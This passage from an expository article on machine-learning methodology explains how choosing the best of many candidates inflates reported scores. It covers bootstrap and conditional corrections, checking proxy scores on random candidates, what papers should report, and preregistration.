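Each of the 1,000 rounds repeats the selection on one set of records and tests the resulting choice on others. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. The procedure takes 61 training runs, including the one for the final model, compared with 366 for nested cross-validation.

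Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated searches over 50 to 2,000 candidates. Without correction, the winning score was up to 17 percentage points too high. The corrected score tended to be slightly too low. It underestimated performance by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average, and by 3.4 points more in the worst case, which had only 20 records. On nine real datasets with 610 candidates, both methods had low bias, though results varied between datasets.

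The correction assumes that the rows are independent, so recordings from the same person have to be drawn together. It covers only the candidates in the table, and it can't detect a generator that learned from the held-out records. It resamples records but not seeds. If a candidate won because its five networks had lucky seeds, the predictions on the undrawn rows come from those same networks, so the corrected estimate is still somewhat optimistic for anyone who retrains them.

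Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, correct the estimate using only the scores and their standard errors. One of their examples is a trial of job training at 13 American sites, where earnings rose by over $6,500 at one site and by little at the rest. In simulations based on that trial, the usual estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time, and the usual 95% interval contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

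Their conditional method accounts for the winner's score having to beat the runner-up's. Suppose two augmentations score 92.0% and 91.5%, with independent normal errors of 0.95 points. The winner's score must then come from the part of its distribution above 91.5%. The method estimates the winner's true accuracy as the value that would make 92.0% the median of that part, which is about 91.05%. If the runner-up had scored 89%, the correction would be almost zero, but if it had scored 91.9%, the estimate would drop to about 86%.

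Near-ties like the last one also make the conditional intervals extremely wide, a problem that *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) discusses too. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend defaulting to a hybrid method, which combines conditional intervals with ones that hold on average across the possible winners. When they used American data to select neighbourhoods where poor children later earned more, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide with the usual method, 3.6 with the hybrid and 21.5 with the conditional one. They also simulated versions of these data to test a form of shrinkage with a normal prior. Its intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city, because the true effects didn't follow a normal distribution.

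### Why a corrected score leaves the choice unchanged

Tsamardinos and colleagues' method selects the same model as uncorrected cross-validation but reports a lower score for it. Andrews and colleagues also take the selection rule as given, so neither method can recover a better augmentation that scored lower on the benchmark.

A correction can still affect whether the researcher adopts the winner. If the corrected gain over the default is 0.3 points with an interval from −0.8 to 1.4, the researcher has good reason to keep the default. Correcting the score also takes less computation than nested cross-validation, and the saved computation can go towards a better choice. For the same number of trained models, Tsamardinos and colleagues got better models by repeating cross-validation with different folds and then correcting the score than by using nested cross-validation.

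Setting aside half the data gives an unbiased score for the winner but leaves less data for choosing it. In the job-training simulations, choosing with half the data reduced the average true benefit of the chosen site by over 25%.

### Checking the proxy on random candidates

None of these methods helps if the score measures the wrong thing. When a search uses reduced trials, researchers can check the score directly by training some candidates fully and comparing the two rankings. They usually check the top-scoring candidates, which they intend to train fully anyway, but these alone give a misleading comparison.

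Suppose a short trial and full training have a correlation of $r$ over all candidates, and both are normally distributed. If the researcher keeps only high scorers, the spread of the trial scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, and the correlation among those left is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

For the top 10%, $u$ is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.29. With 40 leaders, the 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.56, and the researcher might conclude that a fairly good proxy was useless. This is why the correlations near zero in the one-epoch study are hard to interpret. A poor proxy can also look good if the sample mixes good candidates with a few that ruin the images. Almost any proxy will separate those two groups, so the correlation will be high even if the proxy can't rank the good candidates.

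A random sample from everything the search tried avoids the first distortion, and a plot of the results will reveal the second. With 30 random candidates and a true correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 0.3 to 0.8, enough to tell a useful proxy from a worthless one.

The researcher should train some of the leading candidates as well as a random sample, because the sample can easily miss a rare fault. In Smith's pool of 114 DNA programs, 30 random draws would have had only a 26% chance of including the one pathological program. Subtracting the average of ten random candidates from the average of ten leaders also gives the benefit of the search without the need to interpret a correlation.

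Fully training 30 candidates can take a lot of compute. If each run were as long as AutoAugment's longest final runs, 30 runs of even the small network would take about 1,900 GPU hours, over a third of the GPU hours used in AutoAugment's search.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a winning score only if they know the candidates it was chosen from. The entries below are invented for a version of the study with 600 records.

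| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Every candidate tried | Four generators, three amounts and five prompts, 60 in all, plus two generators dropped after a first look |
| Selection rule | Highest mean accuracy over the inner folds, with near-ties going to the smaller amount of synthetic data |
| Seeds | One per candidate in the search, ten new ones for the winner and the baseline |
| Paired difference | Winner minus no synthetic data, on the same records and splits: 1.2 points, 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.7 |
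| Fixed in advance | Candidates, rule and main comparison, but not the filter for odd-looking records |

A study should pair the differences because single runs rank methods unreliably. Fregonara and colleagues repeated their tuning with new splits and settings, choosing by validation score each time. On average, between 2.5 and 7.2 of the 28 pairs of network designs changed order from one run to another. They recommend reporting the share of repeated runs in which one method beats the other, counting a tie as half a win.

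Intervals from a few seeds also tend to be too narrow, and augmentation papers often use three to five seeds. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% of the time with 200.

Few studies have counted what papers report. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined 101 studies in one field, where models predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The most common number of repetitions was one. Only 46 studies used significance tests, and 28 of those adjusted for multiple tests. The median number of tests was 24. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, 24 unadjusted tests at the 5% level would have a 71% chance of producing at least one false finding.

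Researchers can report part of their selection process in a checklist. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026) includes one that covers how many values the researchers tried for each hyperparameter, how they chose the final setting, how many runs lie behind each result and whether they used significance tests. They answered that they had reported the first three but had not used significance tests. A checklist makes omissions visible, but it won't reveal tuning that researchers don't recognize as tuning.

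Researchers can limit the effect of selection by preregistering a study, which means publishing their plan before they see the results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a 2023 preregistration template for predictive models. Researchers using the template fix the research question, data, any transformations, metrics and baselines before anyone uses the test set. AI conferences and journals didn't require preregistration as of late 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

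*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is valuable even when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, because the low cost removes the main obstacle to trying one variation after another until something works. The same argument applies to one-epoch augmentation trials. Researchers who preregister can still explore, as long as they label whatever they added after registering.

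The available evidence on whether preregistration helps comes from individual cases. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of what language models retain during training, lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also named in advance seven results that would count against its claims, and two of them occurred. An ordinary paper might not have reported those two. In the compression study, the researchers wrote a program to enforce the preregistration rules but later found no evidence that it had ever run.

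Yang and Shi's study shows that preregistration doesn't prevent a biased score. In several preregistered stages, letting Claude models read the results of about 100 cheap experiments before proposing hypotheses appeared to raise their score. Yang and Shi had used other language models to judge how surprising each hypothesis was. The score was biased because they had asked these judges only how likely an effect was to be higher, not whether it might be lower or absent. When they corrected the question and rescored the results in another preregistered stage, the gain disappeared.
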